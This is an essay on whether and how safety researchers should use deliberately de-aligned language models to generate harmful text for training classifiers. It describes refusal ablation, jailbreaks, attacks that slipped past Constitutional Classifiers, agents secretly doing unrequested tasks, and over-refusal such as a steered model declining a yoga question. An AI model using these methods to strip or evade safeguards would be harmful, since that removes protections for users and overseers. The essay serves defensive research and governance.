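# Governing safety research that depends on deliberately de-aligned models

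## What a de-aligned model is and why classifier research uses one

A de-aligned model is a language model whose refusal behaviour someone has deliberately removed. It will usually write things the original model would refuse to write, such as a convincing fraud email or a piece of racist propaganda. Criminals have uses for such a model, but so do some safety researchers, who use the harmful text it produces to train filters for other models.

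A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or see how they are used.

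A model gets most of its knowledge from internet text, some of which is harmful. As *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes, developers usually then train the model further to decline harmful instructions while staying helpful with ordinary ones. Researchers call this trained behaviour refusal. Refusals have recently become less blunt. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training that favours a safe partial answer, with cautions and alternatives, over a flat "no".

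Refusal training can fail. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past it, and a universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that works on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. Developers therefore add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones or send them for review. Some classifiers read only the prompt, while others read the answer. Developers need harmful completions to train the second kind. These are answers that supply the harmful content someone asked for.

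### What removing refusal changes

At each step, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the list, and some directions track recognisable properties of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that tracks refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers erased the direction, the models refused far fewer of them and gave harmful answers. When the researchers added the direction, the models began refusing harmless requests too. One declined to list the physical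 benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights makes the erasure permanent. Removing refusal by editing a model's internals, without retraining it, is called refusal ablation, or "abliteration" among hobbyists.

The edit mostly changed the models' willingness to answer. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, the largest edited model of each family scored within 1.5 points of its original. But scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that trigger refusal.

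A model that has stopped refusing also still encodes which requests are harmful. Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, retrained three models on harmful material until they overwhelmingly complied with harmful requests. They then trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the models' internal activity. In the later layers, the probes scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, about the same as on the unaltered models. Because the researchers trained new probes for each model, the result shows that the information is still present, but not that the original safety mechanism survived intact.

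Other work suggests why a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) reviews experiments that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This separation may differ between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusal depended on a representation of harm in two of four models and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

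Refusal ablation removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, but it does not teach the model anything or make it malicious. For someone judging a project, this means that a weak model stays weak after ablation, and that a de-aligned model can contribute no more to a crime than the original's knowledge allows.

Later studies have qualified the view that refusal works like a single switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of prompts that call for a refusal or something like one, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction, and some pairs of directions had almost nothing in common. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often it refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.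 Models with the safety direction erased still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

De-aligning a model can also make it less capable. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, examined altered models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that their mathematics scores changed by anywhere from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the method and the model.

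De-aligning a model can also change its disposition. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two open models and their edited copies make 21,600 weekly predictions about whether shares on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. The unaltered models never refused this task, so any difference had to be a side effect of the edit. The edited copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other, and used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Stated confidence went down in one family and up in the other. A de-aligned model can therefore differ from the original in more than its refusals, and a classifier trained on its writing may learn some mannerisms that only the edited copy has.

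### Three sources of unrefused text

One way to obtain a model that answers harmful requests is to edit an existing model, which requires no examples of harmful answers. Retraining, the older method, continues a model's training on new examples until it stops refusing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, distinguishes two kinds of retraining. Some people train the model on material full of harmful content to make it better at producing more, while others train it on conversations with the refusals removed.

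The difference matters to a reviewer because training on harmful content can add ability as well as remove refusals, so the reviewer cannot assume that the altered model has only the knowledge the original had. The training may also cause misbehaviour well outside its subject, as narrow retraining did in earlier work that Fafuła cites. "We fine-tuned an open model" is therefore an incomplete description of a project unless the applicant also says what the model was fine-tuned on.

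*SafeAligner* (2024), for example, used harmful answers to build a defense against jailbreaks. To get them, it retrained an open model of eight billion parameters on a small published set of dangerous questions and answers, then had the model respond to 1,171 harmful queries. Six people, working in pairs for about six hours each, sorted through the results and kept 628 items.

A helpful-only model, by contrast, is a developer's internal version of its own model, trained to follow instructions and never trained to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People compared pairs of answers, and the company trained one set of models on judgements of helpfulness alone and another on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. "De-aligned" is strictly the wrong word for a helpful-only model, because nothing has been removed from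 it, but it will write harmful text just as a de-aligned model will. It has the full ability of a commercial model, and its developer does not distribute it.

### Why a classifier needs harmful text

A classifier learns from labelled examples. To recognise harmful answers, it needs many examples of them, along with harmless answers on the same subjects. The models best able to write realistic harmful answers have been trained to refuse.

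Builders of training sets often work around this by taking harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from models without it, as Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. They found the effect of this split in one widely used training set, where 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts were refusals, all labelled "harmless". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the language of refusal as itself a sign of safety.

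To test this, they inserted stock refusal sentences into answers already known to be harmful, without changing the harmful content. They tried three such sentences at the start of each answer, and for 37.7 per cent of the answers at least one of them changed the worst-affected classifier's verdict from harmful to harmless. Unrelated sentences did so for 0.7 per cent. Two classifiers built on a dataset with a broader range of safe answers, including redirections and explanations of the danger, changed their verdicts on only about 5 per cent, close to their rate for unrelated sentences. A team that uses a de-aligned model to get enough harmful examples can therefore still end up with a poor classifier if all its harmless examples are refusals.

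Researchers now commonly have language models write the harmful material. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) describes growing use of such synthetic datasets to train and test detectors. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), researchers had a de-aligned open model write five responses to each item in a collection of harmful knowledge, choosing that model because it would answer without a jailbreak. They also had de-aligned models rewrite 200 harmful forum posts, and an automated moderation service classified 184 of the rewrites as still harmful. Tests on those 184 pairs found no significant difference in results between the real and rewritten posts, which is some evidence that synthetic text can substitute for real text.

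*BELLS-O* (2026), a test of safety classifiers, used a de-aligned open model on a smaller scale. The researchers needed 1,400 sample requests, both harmful and benign. They wrote some by hand, took others from existing datasets and had the model write 380. A second model filtered the output, people checked what was left, and the team then paraphrased the synthetic samples to remove patterns typical of the model that wrote them.

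That filtering is necessary because an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless or harmless. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that only about three quarters of the altered models' non-refusals were harmful. The paper also found that newer open models are not uniformly harder to alter than their predecessors. Some projects can avoid using harmful answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, describes a classifier that judges only requests.

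### The Constitutional Classifiers pipeline

The best-documented case of using harmful text for protection comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sought to stop universal jailbreaks that would extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a novice attempting such a complex task needs reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions, so a defence that interrupts the series removes most of the help.

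They began with a "constitution", a written list of rules that sorts subjects into permitted and forbidden. In the chemical version, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. The permitted half matters as much as the forbidden half because without it the classifier tends to block anything that mentions the subject.

A helpful-only model then wrote requests covering all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and refusals left among the harmful examples would train the classifier to flag refusals as harmful, so another model removed them. Each remaining item took its label from the rule used to prompt it.

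The team then augmented the data, making altered copies of each example so that the classifier would not depend on one phrasing. They translated the text into other languages, paraphrased it and rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of existing jailbreaks and had it invent new ones. Finally, they mixed in large pools of harmless text from outside contractors to limit false alarms.

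The researchers trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the incoming request. The other reads the answer as the guarded model writes it and estimates, at every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model stops writing. The output classifier must train on dangerous answers that a person or a model has written in full, so that it can learn what such an answer looks like when it is only one-third written.

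Sharma and colleagues also used the helpful-only model in testing. To decide whether a jailbreak had succeeded, they compared the extracted answer with the one the helpful-only model gives when asked directly. A group without an unrestricted model therefore lacks this basis for comparison as well as a source of training data.

### How well the classifiers held

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red teaming, or paying people to attack it. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would draw out answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that drew out answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. However, the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary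 traffic, too much for any company to deploy it.

An improved version brought that cost down. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the success rate fell from 86 per cent without classifiers to 4.4 per cent with them. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs by 23.7 per cent. The company then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Some 339 people got past at least one of its eight questions, four got past all eight, and one of those four had found a universal jailbreak. (Anthropic's later summary credits that jailbreak to a bug bounty, but the earlier bounty on the prototype produced none.)

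*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further weaknesses in the first generation. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer to look harmless to a classifier that was not given the question. The successor therefore judges each answer together with the request. A low-compute probe like the one Tian and colleagues used screens all traffic by reading the guarded model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a stronger classifier. The training data still comes from the same kind of synthetic pipeline.

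In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious flaw in this system and no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic over a month, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1 per cent to computation. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends partly on who they are. Participants in the bounty programme for an intermediate version also found none, but experts outside the programme then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

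Still, the improvement in about a year is large, and it depended on a supply of harmful text. This is the strongest practical argument for letting researchers generate such text. But the company that achieved the improvement had its own unrestricted model, so the argument does not automatically apply to a group that would have to make one.

### Outside the large developers

University groups usually have no helpful-only model, so they use open weights. They can alter the weights themselves, as the *SafeAligner* team did, or download one of the many versions that other people have already altered. Either way, the project ends up with a model that will write harmful text on request and, before long, a collection of that text.

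Most universities already have a review process, but it was designed for other dangers. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) protects people who take part in research. In a 2025 comparison of altered models, Young states that the work involved no human subjects and so required no IRB approval. That reasoning is sound under the board's remit, which is to judge whether a study might hurt its participants, because a study of downloaded models has no participants. Young also discusses misuse, and argues that defenders must understand how safety training fails before they can build something sturdier. But the IRB rule requires nobody except the researcher to weigh that argument.

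Arditi and colleagues were in a similar position. They disclosed that their method could remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than five dollars of computing. They judged that this did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, since people could already remove refusal by retraining. They may well have been right, but they were assessing their own work.

A researcher might be glad to share some of the decisions that arise. The *BELLS-O* team declined, on ethical grounds, to write examples by hand for the category of harm to minors. Existing datasets held too few, so the team increased the share written by the de-aligned model. There may be good reasons for that choice, but an outsider would have questions about it.

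Researchers have begun to call for firmer controls. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous knowledge inside language models, recommends access controls, logging, retention procedures and institutional review wherever people handle hazardous models and their output. The study exposed two hired annotators to requests involving violence, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and its authors keep that raw material under controlled access.

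## Deciding whether a project needs a de-aligned model

Some classifier projects can do without a de-aligned model. A reviewer should settle this before considering containment or law, because a team that never makes the model has nothing to contain. Four questions, taken in this order, will usually decide it:

1. Does the classifier judge requests or answers?
2. Does suitable data already exist?
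3. Can data on a milder subject, or text made in some other way, stand in for the harmful answers?
4. Can the team answer its question without generating harmful content at all?

### Requests or answers

A classifier that reads only requests has to be trained on harmful requests, which are much easier to get than harmful answers. A person can write a harmful request without knowing how to carry it out, and reading it rarely teaches anyone how.

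Astroware AI assembled 1,259,451 requests to build *HaloGuard 1.0*, a request classifier it released in July 2026. About 35 per cent of the requests were harmful, 48 per cent were harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17 per cent were ordinary. Like Anthropic, the company started from a written constitution, which it divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. A model then wrote harmful requests and paired them with harmless ones that shared their subject and vocabulary but had a different purpose. A request for help with arson, for instance, might be paired with a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants. Because the alarming words appear in both, the pairs teach the classifier to judge what the user wants to do.

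The smaller of the two versions, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 90.9 out of 100 on F1 across seven public tests. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best of eight other open classifiers, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. So the developers built a competitive classifier without using any harmful answers.

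It is less clear whether they did it without an unrestricted model, because the developers do not name the model that wrote the English requests. Versions of the general-purpose models Qwen, GPT-OSS and Grok translated the requests into 46 languages. These models sometimes refused, and one refusal in Swahili got past an English keyword filter and entered the data labelled "harmless". The team then began comparing the meaning of each translation with 16 stock refusals and dropping any that were too similar. They typically lost 5 to 20 per cent of the harmful records in each language to refusals. A reviewer can cite this project as evidence that a request classifier can be trained without harmful answers, but not as evidence that ordinary models will write all the harmful requests.

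The lost records may not have mattered much. The smaller version of the classifier wrongly flagged 68.5 per cent of harmless requests in South Asian languages and 62.7 per cent in Southeast Asian ones, but only 22.5 per cent in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The developers attributed the high rates partly to a shortage of harmful examples in the South and Southeast Asian languages, which refusals had made worse. Their own figures don't fit that explanation, because harmful requests made up 28.7 per cent of the South Asian data and 30.1 per cent of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4 per cent of the data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

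A request classifier cannot catch harm that appears only in the answer. The developers acknowledge that a request their classifier has passed can still lead to a harmful answer, and that a safe request can become unsafe when combined with a retrieved document or earlier turns. They plan to add an answer classifier. An applicant has a reason to seek harmful answers if the project aims to catch such cases, but not if it only screens incoming requests.

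Monitors that judge a request by reading the guarded model's internal activity complicate the decision, because for them it matters whether the model refuses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a recipe that trains a monitor on about 100 harmful requests the model refused and 100 harmless ones it answered. Because the model refused every harmful request in this data, the monitor may learn to detect a coming refusal instead of harm. The recipe tries to prevent this by adding harmful requests that the model answered, but safety-trained models answer almost none of the requests in the two standard collections used. In 14 of 15 cases, the model still refused at least 95 per cent of the harmful examples. A de-aligned model would supply the missing examples, but its internal activity might differ from that of the model the monitor is supposed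 to guard.

### Data that already exists

A team building an answer classifier should first look at what others have published. The two public training sets that Feng and colleagues audited contain about 10,600 and 23,300 non-refusal answers to harmful prompts, though not all of these answers are harmful. A project that reuses such answers doesn't have to run an unrestricted model to get them.

Fixing faults in the existing data does not always require more harmful text. Some classifiers mistake the language of refusal for safety, and two remedies for this need none. The dataset behind the more robust classifiers in Feng and colleagues' tests includes 5,200 extra safe answers written by an ordinary open model. Feng and colleagues instead suppressed a small set of internal components in seven already trained classifiers. Before the change, adding a stock refusal to the start of a harmful answer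 could flip the verdict to harmless in 16.4 per cent of cases on average, compared with 3.4 per cent afterwards. This fault is therefore not a good reason for an applicant to use a de-aligned model.

Other teams have plenty of text but no labels. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, had a model reason before labeling each item, trained it to give the same labels without reasoning, and repeated the cycle five times. The final model did almost as well as one trained on the correct labels. A company with many unlabeled conversations may therefore be able to use them without generating new ones.

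Sometimes the data is missing, perhaps because the subject is new or because published sets cover it thinly. The applicant should then say what is missing and where the team looked. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, the researchers considered searching the internet for harmful material but used a de-aligned model because searching would take too long. They also cited earlier research that had used synthetic data. The model wrote 2,500 answers, and an automated moderation service flagged 1,357 of them as harmful. Saving time is a real benefit, but a reviewer could fairly ask how much time the model saved and whether published collections would have been enough. The team did exclude child sexual abuse material from the project altogether, which is a sensible way to apply the test because a project may need generated answers on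 one subject and not on another.

### Substituting a related subject

If no data exists on a very dangerous subject, a team might train a classifier on a less dangerous one and hope that it generalizes. Martin and Roger tested how far such classifiers generalize.

The team first needed dialogues about cyberattacks and chemical weapons. A helpful-only model generated ten kinds of user and 200 scenarios, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. It then wrote short exchanges for each combination, complying in detail in the unacceptable ones. This produced 53,333 dialogues for the cyber set. A stronger model graded them, and the team removed those that did not match their intended label, leaving 46,623.

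The researchers then trained open models of 8 to 235 billion parameters to read a transcript and give a one-word verdict, with separate versions for the cyber dialogues, the chemical dialogues and, as an unrelated control, film reviews. They tested each version on records of AI agents doing programming work. Some of the agents had secretly carried out a task nobody had asked for. Training on the cyber dialogues gave 75 per cent of the improvement that came from training directly on similar agent records. Of the three training sets, the cyber dialogues were the closest to the test and transferred best.

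This is encouraging for substitution, but it does not settle the case a reviewer is most likely to face. The 75 per cent figure measures a move from cyberattacks to misbehaving software agents, not how well a classifier trained on fraud, say, would recognise instructions for a chemical weapon. Most of the experiments also used a single family of models.

In the same study, models trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though their instructions limited them to cyberattacks. Martin and Roger treat this as a failure, and further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected it. A team hoping to substitute one subject for another might welcome it, because it suggests that the classifier had learned something general about harmful exchanges. But a chemistry filter also has to allow legitimate questions from students and chemists, and it cannot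 learn from cyber dialogues which chemistry is permitted. Simply adding harmless chemistry to the harmful cyber material would not solve this, since the classifier could then learn that chemistry is always safe.

A mixture is more promising. Martin and Roger combined a small set of agent records with cyber dialogues, and performance was still improving when the dialogues outnumbered the records by 14 to 1. If the same holds for other subjects, related data can reduce the amount of dangerous text a project needs, perhaps greatly, though not to zero. A reviewer can therefore ask an applicant to start with the milder material and justify the amount of dangerous text they add.

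Substituting a milder subject also does not remove the need for a model that will comply. Here a helpful-only model wrote the cyber dialogues, which are also hazardous. Substitution helps most when published data on the milder subject already exists or an ordinary model will write about it.

### Steering an ordinary model

A team can also push an unaltered model towards bad answers. In activation steering, researchers find the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a quality such as toxicity and add it at each step as the model produces text, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the project never holds an altered model that someone could copy, though it still produces a collection of bad text.

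Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, asked whether such text makes good training data. They chose four kinds of bad answer:

- unfaithful answers, which contradict a supplied document or add to it
- toxic answers
- hallucinations, or invented facts
- sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily

For each kind, they estimated the direction from 128 pairs of good and bad examples. They then took an existing training set, kept its good answers and replaced its bad ones with steered text from a 7-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they made a second version whose bad answers came from a model that had simply been told to misbehave. They trained a classifier on each version and tested it on real answers.

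The scores below run from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect. The steered column gives the best result from any setting.

| Kind of bad answer | Original data | Prompted text | Best steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Steered text beat prompted text on three of the four, but only with the right settings. Deshpande and colleagues tried 112 combinations of method, strength and kind of answer, and 29 beat prompting. In another 24 runs on unfaithfulness, they steered a single layer of the model instead of all of them, and 12 beat prompting. In total, 41 of 136 attempts succeeded.

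Even "three of four" slightly overstates steering's advantage, because it compares the best of many steered runs, picked by their final test scores, with a single prompted run. In practice, a team has to choose its settings beforehand, using separate validation data. Based on the validation scores that Deshpande and colleagues report, such a team would have chosen a setting for hallucination that scored 0.988, just below prompting, so steering would have won on two of four.

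Steering harder did not reliably produce better training data. It generally brought out more of the intended quality, but the answers became less coherent and more alike. For unfaithfulness, the classifiers did best on average at a moderate strength. For hallucination, three of the four steering methods gave better classifiers at the strongest setting than at the weakest, while the fourth gave a much worse one. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the runs that showed the most of the quality tended to produce worse classifiers. The same may be true of de-aligned models. An applicant who shows only that a model readily complies has not shown that its output is coherent or varied enough to be useful.

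All four concepts were mild. None requires a model to give dangerous instructions, and ordinary models already hallucinate and flatter. Toxicity is the closest of the four to what safety training suppresses, and none of the 28 steered runs on toxicity matched prompting. A reviewer should therefore not reject an application to study weapons or serious crime on the grounds that the team could have used steering. But an applicant studying sycophancy or hallucination should explain why steering or plain prompting would not be enough.

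### Assessing a model without generating anything

Some projects do not need harmful text because they study the model itself rather than its output. The clearest example comes from research on child sexual abuse material. In the United States and several other jurisdictions, trying to generate this material is illegal whatever the purpose, so researchers cannot do it even to test whether a model can produce it.

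People specialise image models by training small add-on files called adaptors, which they share on public sites. Some offenders make adaptors that produce abuse images. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to recognise these files without generating any images. Their team included researchers from Thorn, a child-protection organisation.

An image model of this kind turns random noise into a picture over many steps. The researchers attached an adaptor, fed the model noise with no prompt, and recorded its internal activity as it ran, without ever converting the result into an image. They averaged the recordings over many samples of noise to get a numerical signature for each adaptor, then trained a simple classifier to sort the signatures.

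Suriyakumar and colleagues developed the method on lawful material, training 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They then tested it on abuse-specialised adaptors for three image models (18, 34 and 74 adaptors). The classifier identified every one, and its highest false-alarm rate on ordinary adaptors was 4.21 per cent. They warn against reading this as near-perfect detection in real use, and the warning is justified because they had so few examples.

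The researchers also checked whether the noise method relied on a superficial cue. On one public site, adaptors for adult content tended to change the model more than ordinary ones did, so a classifier that read the adaptor files directly could succeed by measuring the size of the change. When the researchers rescaled the files to remove that difference, the direct method's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the noise method's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This matters in practice because an offender could rescale files the same way.

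The study still needed dangerous models, because the classifier had to learn from real examples. Authorised organisations held the abuse-specialised adaptors, and the researchers never possessed them. The researchers also chose not to tune the noise to separate the adaptors more sharply, a common refinement, because the tuned noise might have led a model to produce an illegal image. Both choices could also work for a language-model project. A team can develop its method on a lawful or milder stand-in, then ask an organisation that already holds the dangerous material to run the final test.

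The method does not transfer directly to language models, which do not start from noise, but comparable work is possible. For example, the probes that Tian and colleagues used to study models' internal activity do not require a harmful answer. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that assessing models without having them generate output could complement ordinary testing for bioweapons, cyberattacks and hate speech, partly because reviewers would not have to read as much disturbing material.

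This method does not help a team that wants to train a classifier to read answers. It sorts models by what someone has trained them to do, and it works only for direct specialisation, so it may miss a harmful ability that arises from combining several harmless-looking adaptors. But if an applicant wants to know whether an altered model has become dangerous, a reviewer should ask why the study has to generate any outputs.

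### Whether substitutes miss realistic answers

Researchers who want to use a de-aligned model can reply that all these substitutes are poor imitations. A classifier should train on detailed, fluent answers from capable models, they can argue, because those are what it will have to classify. Some of the evidence suggests that realism does matter. The original data beat both kinds of generated text in all four of Deshpande and colleagues' tests, by a wide margin for sycophancy. In Martin and Roger's study, the subject closest to the target transferred best.

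A de-aligned model will not necessarily supply the harmful examples a team needs to train a classifier. Young gave 972 harmful prompts to 42 altered models and had two classifiers judge the answers that were not refusals. Depending on the model, the first classifier labelled between 48.1 and 88.8 per cent of these answers harmful, and the second between 15.8 and 75.9 per cent. The share of usable material therefore depends heavily on both the model and the classifier used to judge it. If the team uses an existing classifier to label its training data, the new classifier will inherit the existing one's mistakes, so people will have to check at least a sample of the labels.

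The output may be unrealistic in other ways. De-aligning can weaken a model or change how it responds, as Fafuła found with share predictions, and a small open model may write vaguer instructions than the commercial model the classifier will guard. An applicant who cites realism as a reason for using a de-aligned model should say what the generated answers are meant to resemble and how the team will check the resemblance.

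A team could settle much of this by training two classifiers, one on existing data and safer substitutes and the other on the same material plus a de-aligned model's answers, then testing both on harmful answers from real use. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison. Anthropic's classifiers performed well after training on a helpful-only model's output, but that result doesn't show how well they would have performed without it.

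Deshpande and colleagues come closest, although they compared steering with prompting and used no de-aligned model. They considered adding steered text to the original bad answers instead of replacing them, but rejected that design because the scores bunched together. Even with poor steered text, the classifier did about as well as it had with the original data alone. This suggests that more generated examples may change little for a team that already has good real ones. The evidence again comes from mild subjects, and it may not apply to a team with almost no real examples.

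If no published comparison exists, a reviewer can ask the applicant to run a small one. The team would first train a classifier without any de-aligned output and test it on existing harmful answers. The test sets can be small. The two that Feng and colleagues used contain 282 and 394 harmful answers. If the classifier does well enough, the project can go ahead without a de-aligned model. If it fails on particular subjects or kinds of answer, the team can use those failures to decide what the de-aligned model should write.

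The reviewer can also use the pilot to limit the number of answers approved. Deshpande and colleagues trained working classifiers on 681 to 1,500 bad examples of each kind, and the *SafeAligner* team kept only 628 items. These were different tasks, so the numbers are not a standard, but they suggest that a first approval could cover hundreds or a few thousand answers on named subjects, with more to follow only if the classifier measurably improves.

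## Estimating the added risk when such models are already common

Once a team has shown that it needs a de-aligned model, a reviewer has to judge the project's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. An applicant can fairly point out that anyone with a computer can already download one of thousands of de-aligned models. How far this lowers the marginal risk depends on what those models can do and whether they could replace the material the project will hold.

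### Counting altered models

The most recent count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched the main public site for sharing open models with 55 search terms, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had posted there. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3 per cent of them as irrelevant. The rest, which people had posted between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of:

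- 3,471 original altered models
- 8,164 repackaged copies
- 547 merges, which blend an altered model with other models
- 178 harmful datasets

Repackagers mostly compress models so they can run on home computers. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, so taking down the original rarely removes the model from circulation.

Output rose sharply after November 2025, when a new tool automated the removal of refusals. Producers posted about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. However, 10a Labs traced only a little over half of the new models to the tool. The others came to about 150 a month, still well above the earlier average. Some of their makers may have used the tool without saying so, and output may already have been rising, so it is unclear from these averages how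 much of the growth the tool caused.

Earlier counts gave different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 "uncensored" models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each). In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the same hosting site listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024.

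| Source | Data up to | How it found the models | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keyword search, then sorting by a language model | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Links between models and the models or data they came from | 11,598 | Any model without safeguards, including copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keyword search | 8,608 | Originals and copies together |
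| NPR | May 2026 | The hosting site's own listing | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated |

Compressed copies account for much of the difference between the two counts. Without them, the total in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* falls to 2,951. The comparable figure from 10a Labs is 4,018, which covers originals and merges over a different period.

The definitions differ too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes base models that nobody trained to refuse, one of which had nearly 20 million downloads. Such a model may well answer harmful requests, but nobody de-aligned it. Sokhansanj used "roleplay" as a search term, which may have brought in storytelling models whose makers never changed the models' refusal behavior.

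The counts are also not equally reliable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested its method on 2,436 models the researchers had already labelled, and it classified 98.9 per cent correctly, compared with 74.2 per cent for simple keyword matching. The researchers also put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models from their "uncensored" group, which answered 69 per cent without refusing, compared with 23 per cent for 22 guarded models. 10a Labs relied on keywords and a single pass by a language model, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so its error rate is unknown. It also searched only one site, so it would have missed models shared privately or elsewhere.

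Even with these faults, all of the counts show that altered models are common. If three in ten of the 3,471 originals were mistakes, more than 2,400 would remain. But a reviewer can't tell from the totals how many of the models are any good.

### What altered models can do

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. (The 80.0 figure is from the journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*; 10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent, citing a preprint.) The sample favoured large and recent models from each family, so the average may not hold for the whole collection. Compliance did not vary consistently with size, and one model of about 14 billion parameters complied more often than many larger ones.

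Size does affect how much a willing model knows. At the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models with and without their safeguards. They scored each model by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on related test questions

The test questions are harmless multiple-choice items on subjects close to the dangerous ones. In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5 per cent for most of the original models to as much as 95 per cent. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95 per cent of the time, multiplying accuracy by compliance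 would give them scores of about 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the originals stayed below 0.05 at every size. The gap between guarded and unguarded models therefore widens as models grow. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

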